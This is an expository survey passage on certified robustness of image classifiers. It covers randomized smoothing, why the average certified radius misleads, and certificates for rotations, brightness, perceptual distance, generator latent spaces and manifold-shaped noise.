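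Zhou and colleagues prove that if this system certifies a clean image, it can never certify a successful attack on that image. Some mask covers the whole patch. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the masked original, so the classifier returns the original class. That class differs from its prediction for the unmasked attacked image, so the check fails.

A certificate of this type therefore gives information about an attack, but a user under attack gets no certified answer even when the defence has recovered the right class. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that can also certify recovered answers, and it reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images altered with patches 16 pixels wide. The guarantee assumes that each input is either clean or a clean image with one patch, and it doesn't show that the classifier was right about the clean image.

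### Why test sets hide the problem

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so benchmark scores leave out certified mistakes. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, certified accuracy was 56.1%, but the system issued certificates for about 70 of every 100 photographs. About 14 of those 70 certificates accompanied a wrong answer, and a user would have no way of telling which.

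Researchers could show the difference by reporting how often certified predictions are correct, which would be 80% for the ImageNet classifier. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* does something similar for networks that predict a number, reporting separate scores for all inputs and for certified ones.

That figure applies only to photographs like those in the test set. If a picture shows an object outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, every possible answer is wrong, but the classifier may still certify one.

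### How a constant classifier can win on average radius

The average certified radius (ACR) counts misclassified images as zero, so it takes correctness into account, but a few very large radii can make up for many zeros. Researchers have used the ACR since 2020, when *MACER* proposed training networks to maximise the certified radius as a substitute for the robust radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, however large, given enough noisy copies of each image. Their argument has three steps:

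1. In a dataset with K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the images. Choose the constant classifier that always returns this class.
2. For each image in that class, all N noisy copies receive the correct label. The certified radius is therefore the sampling ceiling for N copies.
3. The ACR is at least this radius divided by K. The ceiling has no upper limit as N increases, so neither does the ACR.

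The formula for N in the published proof has its fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.

Taking more noisy copies of each image exploits this weakness, but it raises a constant classifier's ACR very slowly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.00 and the usual 100,000 copies, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, and the best network that Sun and colleagues tested has 0.844. The constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image to match that network.

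Adding more noise raises a constant classifier's ACR much more easily, because the ceiling on the radius is proportional to σ and noise cannot make the classifier less accurate. At σ = 2.25 and 100,000 copies, its ACR on CIFAR-10 is 0.86, higher than that of every network in the comparison. An ACR reported without its noise level therefore means very little. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks at the same σ.

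Useful networks can have a milder form of this problem. In an age-estimation experiment, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* reports its largest average radius at the highest noise level tested, although higher noise made the age estimates less accurate.

The number of noisy copies can also change which of two classifiers has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, at σ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.001. One is constant and therefore wrong about half of the images. The other is right about every image, with 90% of the noisy copies in the correct class. The last row of the table extends their example to the standard sample size:

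| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

Between 50 and 100 copies, the accurate classifier's radius grows more because its confidence bound moves closer to the observed 90%. After that, its radius can grow only a little, since it can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, with any number of copies. The constant classifier's maximum radius keeps rising with more copies, so its radius remains larger from 200 copies on.

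Certified accuracy at each radius gives a clearer comparison than the average certified radius (ACR). With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the accurate classifier scores 100% at radius 1.0 and 0% at radius 1.5, while the constant classifier scores 50% at both. The ACR reduces this difference to a single ranking, which favours the constant classifier even though it ignores its input.

### Why easy images dominate the average

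The certified radius rises very steeply when p_A, the probability of the leading class under noise, is close to 1. The slope of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.5σ at a p_A of 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. The next table shows how much an image's radius grows when p_A for the correct class increases, with σ = 1 and no sampling error:

| Increase in p_A | Noisy copies that must change class | Gain in radius |
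|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.49 | 39% | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 9% | 1.04 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.9% | 0.76 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.09% | 0.63 |

Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the ACR as raising it from zero to about three quarters on a hard one. They note that this does not make the improvement on the easy image any easier to achieve.

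The theorem is correct despite the steep slope, and the easy image's guarantee does cover a larger region. The problem is that the ACR gives an extra 0.76 on an image with a radius of 2.3 the same weight as a first certificate of 0.76 on an image that had none. The ACR also increases when a radius extends past the distance at which the correct label changes, even though such a certificate guarantees that the classifier makes a mistake.

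Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 to see how much the average certified radius (ACR) had influenced research. Nine reported the ACR. Ten proposed a customised network and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether neglecting hard images was enough to reproduce the field's progress. They started from the simplest training method, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and made three changes:

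- Partway through training, they discarded every image on which the network was still doing badly under noise. At σ = 1.00 this removed 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often if they had larger certified radii.
- For images that the network already classified well, they searched for noise of the same overall size that would make it fail, and trained on that noise.

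The resulting network had a slightly higher ACR at σ = 0.5 than CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison. The last five columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

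Compared with plain Gaussian training, favouring easy images raised the ACR by 35% but lowered accuracy at radius zero by 9.4 percentage points. CAT-RS shows a smaller version of the same trade-off. Measured by gradient size, the average easy image had about four times as much influence on the network as the average hard one in CAT-RS training, but less than half as much in plain Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could have a high ACR without ever learning to recognise certain people.

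The new network clearly leads earlier methods only at σ = 1.00, where its ACR is 0.844 and that of CAT-RS is 0.815. At σ = 0.25, the new network scores 0.564 and CAT-RS scores 0.562, and three runs of the new method averaged 0.561. On ImageNet, the new method reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement over plain Gaussian training but did not set a record.

Discarding hard images also did less damage than the argument implies. At σ = 0.5, discarding without the other two changes raised the ACR to 0.627 and left accuracy at radius zero at 68.4%, almost the same as in plain Gaussian training. The large losses came when Sun and colleagues added the search for damaging noise. At σ = 1.00, however, discarding alone reduced accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

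The experiments therefore show that a higher ACR can hide a loss of accuracy on hard images, but they don't show that the increase is worthless. Someone who needs a guarantee at radius 1.0 would prefer the new network's 38.9% to the 23.7% from plain Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii.

### The distribution of p_A as a replacement

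Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels when the number of noisy copies and the failure probability are fixed. When these settings vary, they propose publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from a large number of copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents its main results as certified accuracy by radius.

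A reader can use this distribution to predict certified accuracy without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies per image, with a failure probability of 0.01 and σ = 1.00. Certifying a radius of 0.5 under these settings requires a p_A of at least about 0.81. In this distribution, 31.6% of test images reach that value, so that is the expected certified accuracy. A reader can also convert a published accuracy curve into a distribution.

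One classifier counts as better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its images have a p_A above the threshold. By this rule, neither classifier in the two-class example is better, because the accurate one leads at every threshold up to 0.9 and the constant one leads above that. The rule also leaves many real comparisons undecided. For example, at σ = 0.5, the network that favours easy images has the highest ACR of those tested but the worst results for thresholds below 0.75.

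The proposal works only if p_A means the share of copies that the classifier assigns to the true class. Sun and colleagues formally define it as the share assigned to the most frequent class, whether or not that class is correct. Under that definition, a constant classifier would have a p_A of 1 for every image and beat every other classifier. Their results evidently use the true class, since they treat the share of images with a p_A above one half as ordinary accuracy.

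The distribution contains more information than the ACR, which is a weighted average of it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* writes the ACR as

ACR = ∫ R(p) · f(p) dp, for p from 0.5 to 1,

where f(p) is the density of p_A over the dataset and R(p) is the radius for each value. For a given σ, though, the distribution contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve. It doesn't identify the images with low values, so a network that fails on one person's face and a network whose failures are spread evenly could have identical distributions.

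It also can't show whether a radius is large enough to cover visible changes or so large that it includes images of another class, because both depend on distances between images, which do not appear in p_A. Cullen and colleagues similarly note that a certified radius of 2 around an image would mean something different if every other image in the dataset were within that distance than if none were.

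### The case for certified accuracy

Constant classifiers have low certified accuracy on balanced datasets. A constant classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, at every radius up to the sampling ceiling. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy because a classifier that always predicts the majority class cannot score well unless its predictions are also correct. This protection is weaker when one class dominates the data. If 95% of the test examples are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" has a certified accuracy of 95%.

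The constant classifier's 10% on CIFAR-10 is higher than some published results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy of 8.8% at radius 1.75, 6.7% at 2.00 and 3.1% at 2.50. A CIFAR-10 score below 10% is not evidence that a network can recognise anything at that radius, though this network is clearly more useful overall than a constant one, with 70.5% at radius zero and 45.3% at 0.5. On ImageNet, the same method's 17.0% at radius 2.0 is 170 times the constant classifier's 0.1%.

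Mangal and colleagues give the main argument for certified accuracy, which is that accuracy can't fall below it under any attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, as long as the perturbations leave the true labels unchanged.

Mangal and colleagues state the assumption about true labels and call it mild. That is reasonable for small radii, but the assumption fails for the certified MNIST network that disagreed with people about most of the hand-altered digits.

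Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but argue that certificates may amount to "security theatre", meaning measures that look protective but provide little real protection. Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" could lead a system's owner to neglect other defences. They also warn that an attacker who can see certified radii learns where not to search for adversarial examples, and recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access.

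On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing is far above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack at the same distances. This is good evidence that smoothing provides real protection, even if it rules out only a small part of what an attacker could do.

The claim about users is harder to assess. Cullen and colleagues support it with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. They offer no measurements of how people behave when given a certified classifier, and they call for such studies. Some of the risk also comes from how researchers describe their results. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that a system can "safely use the prediction" when the received image has a certificate. This is correct for attacks within the radius, but a user could easily take it to mean that the prediction is right. In their own ImageNet test, the prediction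 was wrong for one in five certified images.

A system can also refuse to answer when it has no certificate, or pass the image to a person. Mangal and colleagues recommend using certificates this way, but acknowledge that an attacker can alter images until they lose their certificates. This makes the system less useful without causing any wrong answers. It might be a minor nuisance for a photo-sorting service, but a vehicle that has to respond to a road sign cannot wait for someone to look at the picture.

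## Certificates for transformations, perceptual distance and natural variation

People who run a vision system can usually decide whether it must tolerate a tilt of 30 degrees, but few could do so for a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. Researchers have therefore developed certificates that measure changes in more familiar terms, such as angle, brightness, perceptual distance or the differences between similar photographs. The regions these certificates cover can still contain images of another class, and some are harder to interpret than they first appear.

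### Smoothing over angles and brightness

Randomized smoothing can add its noise to the settings of a transformation instead of to the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate an image by many random angles, classify each copy and return the most frequent class. Suppose that turning an image by γ degrees and then by β gives exactly the same result as turning it once by β + γ. Random rotations of a tilted image are then the same as random rotations of the original, except that every angle has shifted by γ. This is the shifted cloud from the proof for pixel noise, in one dimension instead of thousands, so the same formula applies:

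R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is in degrees, R is too. With σ at 30 degrees, a class predicted for 84% of the rotated copies has a certified radius of about 30 degrees, and one predicted for 90% has a radius of about 38 degrees.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to several other transformations. Brightening an image by b adds b to every pixel value, so two successive changes equal one change by their sum. With random brightness changes of standard deviation 0.3, the classifier must assign 91% of the copies to one class to certify every shift up to 0.4. On an ImageNet picture, a shift of 0.4 has an ℓ2 norm of about 155, which is 40 times the largest radius that the 2019 smoothing classifiers could certify.

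The rule for combining changes differs between transformations. Blurring an image twice adds the squares of the two blur widths. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so a contrast change also rescales any earlier brightness change, and Li and colleagues must correct the class probabilities to account for this. They found that exponential noise gives larger radii than Gaussian noise for blur, because a blur width can't be negative.

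The formula for brightness puts no upper limit on pixel values, but an ordinary image file caps them at 1. Brightening a pale sky by 0.4 turns it white in the file, and darkening it by the same amount does not bring back the clouds. The two changes do not cancel, and the proof does not cover the difference.

### Interpolation error in rotation

Rotations of real images do not add up exactly. After a rotation, most new pixels fall between old ones, so software computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old values. Two rotations of 15 degrees apply this averaging twice and leave the image slightly blurrier than one rotation of 30 degrees. The formula above therefore does not by itself give a valid certificate for rotation.

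Li and colleagues solve this with ordinary ℓ2 certificates:

1. Rotate the image to many evenly spaced angles within the range, for example from −30 to 30 degrees.
2. Smooth each rotated image with Gaussian pixel noise. Every one must receive the same class, and the smallest of their ℓ2 radii is R.
3. Compute M, an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one on the list.
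4. If M is less than R, the prediction holds at every angle in the range.

M is calculated by measuring distances at additional angles within each gap and adding an allowance for how fast the distance can change between them. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 556 angles, with 200 finer steps in each gap. The finer steps need only pixel arithmetic, while each of the 556 images may need up to 10,000 noisy copies. Small ℓ2 radii are useful here because a chain of small balls can cover a much wider range of rotation than a single ball.

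Fischer and colleagues smooth in two layers. The outer layer rotates the image at random. The inner layer adds pixel noise to each rotated copy so that interpolation error with an ℓ2 norm up to E doesn't change the copy's classification. They needed an E of 0.45 on MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to cover 99% of images, and about 1.35 on ImageNet. Certifying one ImageNet image with 50 rotations and 2,500 noisy copies of each took about 100 seconds.

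Interpolation also makes it harder to certify an image that someone may already have rotated. A pixel-norm certificate around the received image also covers the original if the alteration was small enough, but rotating a tilted image back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values each pixel of the unknown original could have had, then bound the interpolation error for every original that fits. In their example, one pixel must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. This gives a guarantee for the individual image, but it takes a lot of computation and the bounds are looser. A certificate computed from clean test images, like that of Li and colleagues, supports a statement about accuracy on similar images but doesn't show whether a particular received image has changed class.

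### Certified accuracy under transformations

Fischer and colleagues reported certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees of 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10, 50% on Restricted ImageNet and at most 16% on the full ImageNet. These are corrected results that replace published figures affected by a software bug. For the two ImageNet datasets, they estimated the worst interpolation error from ten random angles instead of bounding it over all angles, so those figures hold only against randomly chosen rotations.

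Li and colleagues then reached 30.4% on ImageNet against any rotation within 30 degrees. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images, in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the most damaging setting:

| Transformation | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
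| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur with a width of up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, contrast and blur, the certified, smoothed network is far more robust than the undefended one. For rotation the two are about equal under attack, and for resizing the undefended network is 13 points better. An attacker who can choose only one angle or one scale has few options to search, so these attack scores are probably close to the true worst case. For resizing alone, then, the smoothed network provides a proof but makes more mistakes. The certificate is more useful when changes combine. With rotation and brightness changes of up to 20%, the undefended network's accuracy under attack falls to 21.2%, while the smoothed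 network's certified accuracy is 26.8%.

Li and colleagues also certified rotation and brightness changes together with any additional perturbation with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.05. The extra perturbation allows for an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely. Certified accuracy was 26.6%. But saving a rotated ImageNet picture as an 8-bit file causes a rounding error of about 0.4, eight times the certified limit. Fischer and colleagues include rounding in their error bounds.

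*GSmooth* (2022) points out that these smoothing methods handle only transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and extends smoothing to more complex ones.

Deterministic methods have also improved. One of them, DeepG, tracks how each pixel's value changes with the rotation angle and encloses the resulting curve between two straight lines. It fits the lines to a sample of angles, then moves them far enough apart to allow for the fastest possible change between samples. A bound-propagation program carries the lines through the network. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of 10 degrees but only 10.6% for rotations of 30 degrees. Their own method certified 63.6% at 30 degrees.

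In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's iterative calculations with formulas that run in parallel on a graphics processor. It is up to 526 times faster, so it can split the range of angles into many small intervals, which tightens the bounds. They report significant results on TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images) with networks not specially trained for rotation. They intend the method for detecting runways from a landing aircraft, where they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on random samples.

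### When a transformation changes the class

A person can check whether an image's true label changes over a range of rotation angles much more easily than over an ℓ2 ball. Checking every whole degree from −30 to 30 means looking at only 61 images, whereas nobody could look at every image in a ball.

Such a check may fail when the transformation is large or the class depends on orientation. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and rotating an "ahead only" arrow by 90 degrees makes it point sideways. A shift of 100 pixels, nearly half the width of an ImageNet picture, can push the main object out of view and leave a different object in the picture.

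The blur results on MNIST show that a radius can be unreasonable even when its unit is familiar. Li and colleagues certify 90.6% of digits for blur with a standard deviation of up to 6 pixels, in images only 28 pixels wide. Many of the digits are probably illegible at the upper limit. Blurring a 3 until it is illegible doesn't turn it into another digit, but a guarantee that the classifier will still label it "3" is of little use.

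### Certificates in perceptual distance

A perceptual distance such as LPIPS is the distance between the feature vectors that a network computes for two images. If the class scores are a function of these features with a known Lipschitz constant, the calculation for Lipschitz networks, applied to features instead of pixels, gives a certified radius in perceptual distance. The certificate covers every image whose features lie within that radius of the original's, even if its pixels are very different.

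This calculation is only as meaningful as the distance, and a learned distance can fail in two ways. An invisible perturbation may move the features so far that the altered image falls outside the certified region. Images that people would put in different classes may also have almost the same features. The region then contains images of more than one class, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives them all the same label, which is wrong for some of them.

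*LipSim* (2023) addresses the first failure. Its features come from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε can change the distance between two images by at most ε. The paper also certifies the task of choosing which of two images is more similar to a reference. If their distances from the reference are 0.30 and 0.50, perturbing the reference by an ℓ2 norm of less than 0.10 changes each distance by less than 0.10, so the answer stays the same.

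A Lipschitz bound does not prevent the second failure. A network that returns the same features for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no attack can change its distances, but it treats a goldfinch and a pineapple as identical. Only tests with people can show whether a stable distance also agrees with human judgement. Even if it does, some regions will probably contain images with different true labels, since a distance that never allowed this would amount to a perfect classifier.

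A certificate for features is also not necessarily a certificate in perceptual distance. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a network's deep features and then derives a radius for the network's ImageNet predictions. It compares this radius with that of ordinary randomized smoothing, so the radius still measures changes to pixels and has all the problems of interpreting an ℓ2 norm.

### Smoothing inside an image generator

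An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Small changes to the code can alter the pose of a face or the colour of a bird, which are hard to describe pixel by pixel. One can add Gaussian noise to the code many times, classify the picture generated from each noisy version, and use the usual formula to compute a certified ℓ2 radius for the code.

A latent radius of 0.5 is no easier to interpret than a pixel radius of 0.5 unless someone knows what the directions mean. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, use five directions in the latent space of a face generator, which correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They set a separate limit εᵢ for each and allow every combination of changes δᵢ with

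√(Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)²) ≤ 1.

A face can therefore change by the full limit in one attribute, or by less in several at once. Pérez and colleagues combine this region with randomized smoothing to certify face recognition systems.

Here the true label is the person's identity, and the method assumes that changes within the limits preserve it. An experimenter can easily test this assumption by generating faces from the region and asking people whether they show the same person. If the limits for age and gender are too wide, the system can be certified only if it treats two different people as one.

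Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify both latent codes and named concepts. Their generator has an intermediate layer that records whether each concept is present, with 15 concepts for bird pictures and 18 for pictures of everyday objects. To smooth over concepts, they flip each one with a fixed probability, generate the picture and classify it. The certified radius is a whole number of flipped concepts.

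With a flip probability of 10%, extending this radius by even a few concepts requires the leading class to win almost all of the noisy copies. Changing one concept can make a given noisy list of concepts up to nine times as likely, because the chance that the list shows that concept's new value rises from 10% to 90%. The share of errors, 1 − p_A, can therefore also grow up to ninefold. To keep its majority after one change, the leading class needs more than 94.4% of the copies before the change. For two changes the factor is 81 and the class needs about 99.4%, and for three it needs 99.93%.

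Flipping a concept can easily change the true label, since concepts often distinguish one bird species from another. If two species differ in only four of the 15 concepts, a certificate for four flips around a typical picture of one species would also cover the concept description of the other.

The certificates also apply only to generated pictures. A photograph may have no latent code that reproduces it exactly, and the proof does not cover the difference between the photograph and its closest reproduction. Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers on pictures where they agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference label. This is reasonable for comparing the classifiers, which was their purpose, but both could be wrong about what the picture shows. The classifier that bases its decision on concepts had larger certified concept radii than the ordinary one on some tasks and smaller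 radii on others.

### Noise shaped by similar photographs

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, avoid both a generator and a fixed list of transformations. They estimate natural variation from the photographs most similar to the one they want to certify:

1. Find the 500 training images closest to the image x in the ℓ2 norm.
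2. Find the directions in which these neighbours vary, by principal component analysis. This gives a set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a variance λⱼ. Five hundred images can vary in at most 499 such directions.
3. Add Gaussian noise along each direction with a standard deviation of σ√λⱼ. Here σ is a multiplier, not an amount of noise per pixel value.
4. Classify 30 noisy copies to choose a candidate class, then 100 more to find a lower bound on its probability p_A.
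5. Compute r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from that bound. The certified region is an ellipsoid around x that extends r√λⱼ in direction j.

The usual theorem applies because dividing each coordinate by √λⱼ gives the noise the same standard deviation in every local direction. Suppose the neighbours have a standard deviation of 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With σ = 0.5, the noise has standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. If r is 0.6, the certified region extends 12 in the first direction and 0.6 in the second.

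The main experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, and a network that detects whether the person is smiling. At σ = 0.5, manifold smoothing had a certified accuracy of 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The test set had only 100 images, but the standard errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

A classifier that always predicted "no smile" would also score 45%. Niazi and colleagues found that heavy ordinary noise made the network predict "no smile" for almost any face, so its certified accuracy approached the share of test images without a smile. The 47-point gap therefore mostly reflects the baseline's complete failure at that noise level.

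Two features of the design made this failure likely. Smoothing classifiers are normally trained on noisy images, but this network was not. Its certified accuracy fell to 45% at σ = 0.2, whereas the 2019 ImageNet classifier, trained with noise, was still useful at σ = 1.00. The same σ also produces very different amounts of noise in the two methods. At σ = 0.5, the typical ℓ2 norm was 194 for ordinary noise and about 30 for manifold noise.

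Niazi and colleagues acknowledge the difference in size and tested it in an appendix. They reduced the ordinary noise to the same typical norm as the manifold noise, and also tried noise of that norm spread equally over the local directions. Certified accuracy, in per cent, was:

| σ | Ordinary noise | Same norm, all directions | Same norm, local directions only | Manifold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
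| 0.02 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2.00 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, matching the norm closes 35 points of the 46-point gap between ordinary and manifold noise. Restricting the noise to the local directions closes another nine, and shaping it by their variances closes the last two, which is two images out of 100. The advantage of the local directions is larger at σ = 1.00 and is probably real. But it comes partly from a weaker guarantee, since the certificate covers only 499 directions, and noise in those disturbs the network less than noise in all 150,528.

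The same problem affects other experiments in the paper. On ImageNet, Niazi and colleagues smoothed a list of concept activations instead of pixels and reported 63.8% against zero at σ = 0.5. In one example from this experiment, at σ = 1.0, ordinary noise moved the list by a distance of 90, while manifold noise moved it by 5.

### How much natural variation the ellipsoid contains

The 92% counts every correctly classified image with a radius above zero, however small. An image can qualify with 66 of its 100 noisy copies in the right class, which gives a radius close to zero. Even when all 100 copies agree, the radius is at most 1.5σ, so at σ = 0.5 the region extends at most 0.75 standard deviations of the neighbours in any one direction.

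That is very little compared with the differences between real photographs. Once each local direction is rescaled by its standard deviation, any two of the 500 neighbours are √(2 × 499), or about 32, units apart, because they differ in hundreds of directions. A region with a radius of 0.75 could contain at most one of them. As in ordinary smoothing, the noise moves images much farther than the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover the noisy faces in the paper's illustrations.

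Measured in pixel space, the region still extends farther in its longest direction than one certified by ordinary smoothing. The published noise sizes imply that it extends at least 2.0 in the ℓ2 norm when all the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 get the same label, whereas ordinary smoothing with the same number of copies could certify at most 0.75.

The region has no thickness outside the local directions. Changing a single pixel by one grey level would almost certainly move an image out of it, and so would the sensor noise in a second photograph taken a moment later. The certificate therefore gives no protection against ordinary adversarial perturbations, and Niazi and colleagues do not present it as a defence against them. The region also excludes nearly every real photograph, including those that differ from the original only in natural ways. It would need some thickness in every other direction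 to include them.

The method can find only kinds of variation present among the neighbours. In one set of tests, Niazi and colleagues used only faces without a certain attribute, such as eyeglasses, to train the smile detector and estimate the directions, and then certified faces that had it. The method still certified many images, but certified accuracy fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and faces without beards. If no neighbour wears eyeglasses, the estimated directions are unlikely to include one that adds or removes eyeglasses.

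Natural variation can also include the feature that determines the label. Niazi and colleagues describe manifold noise on CelebA as altering smiles and opening or closing mouths, while the network's task is to detect smiles. The neighbours can include both smiling and unsmiling faces, so some local directions may lead from one class towards the other. The region is small, so a broad smile is unlikely to disappear within it, but a faint one could. A certificate that the answer stays "smile" would then guarantee an error. The paper's medical example, a lesion on an X-ray that is slightly larger or smaller, carries the same risk, because a doctor's diagnosis may depend on that difference in size. Nobody asked people to label images from the certified regions, which would directly test whether the correct label changes within them.

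### Noise that changes with the image

Manifold smoothing has the same limitation as the noise patterns that a network designs for each clean image. As the paper states, the proof fixes the noise directions and variances at those computed for x, but a deployed system that receives another image z would search for z's neighbours and might use different noise.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show why the usual certificate fails when the noise level σ varies from image to image. When the number of dimensions d is large, Gaussian noise has an almost constant length of σ√d, typically varying by less than 0.2% for an ImageNet picture. If the noise levels at two images differ by 1%, a base classifier could identify the noise level from the length alone and return a different class for each. A certificate based only on class probabilities has to allow for such a classifier, however close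 the two images are.

Súkeník and colleagues calculate how similar the noise levels at two images must be for any certificate to be possible. When p_A is 0.999 at the original image, the level at the other image must be at least 90.8% of the original level on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Certifying a useful distance requires even closer levels. The researchers also develop a valid certificate for noise levels that change slowly enough, and test it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It reduces some of the problems of constant noise, but they consider further improvement necessary.

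Manifold smoothing has a more abrupt version of this problem. Its noise depends on x only through its 500 nearest neighbours, so if z has the same neighbours, the noise is identical and the guarantee holds for the deployed system. If even one neighbour changes, the noise generally occupies a different set of directions. A base classifier could then tell the two kinds of noise apart perfectly, which would rule out any certificate based on class probabilities alone. All but very small movements are likely to change a neighbour, because the 500th and 501st closest images in a large collection are almost equally far away. Using one set of directions for the whole dataset would make the guarantee valid for a deployed system, but the noise would no longer follow the variation around each photograph.
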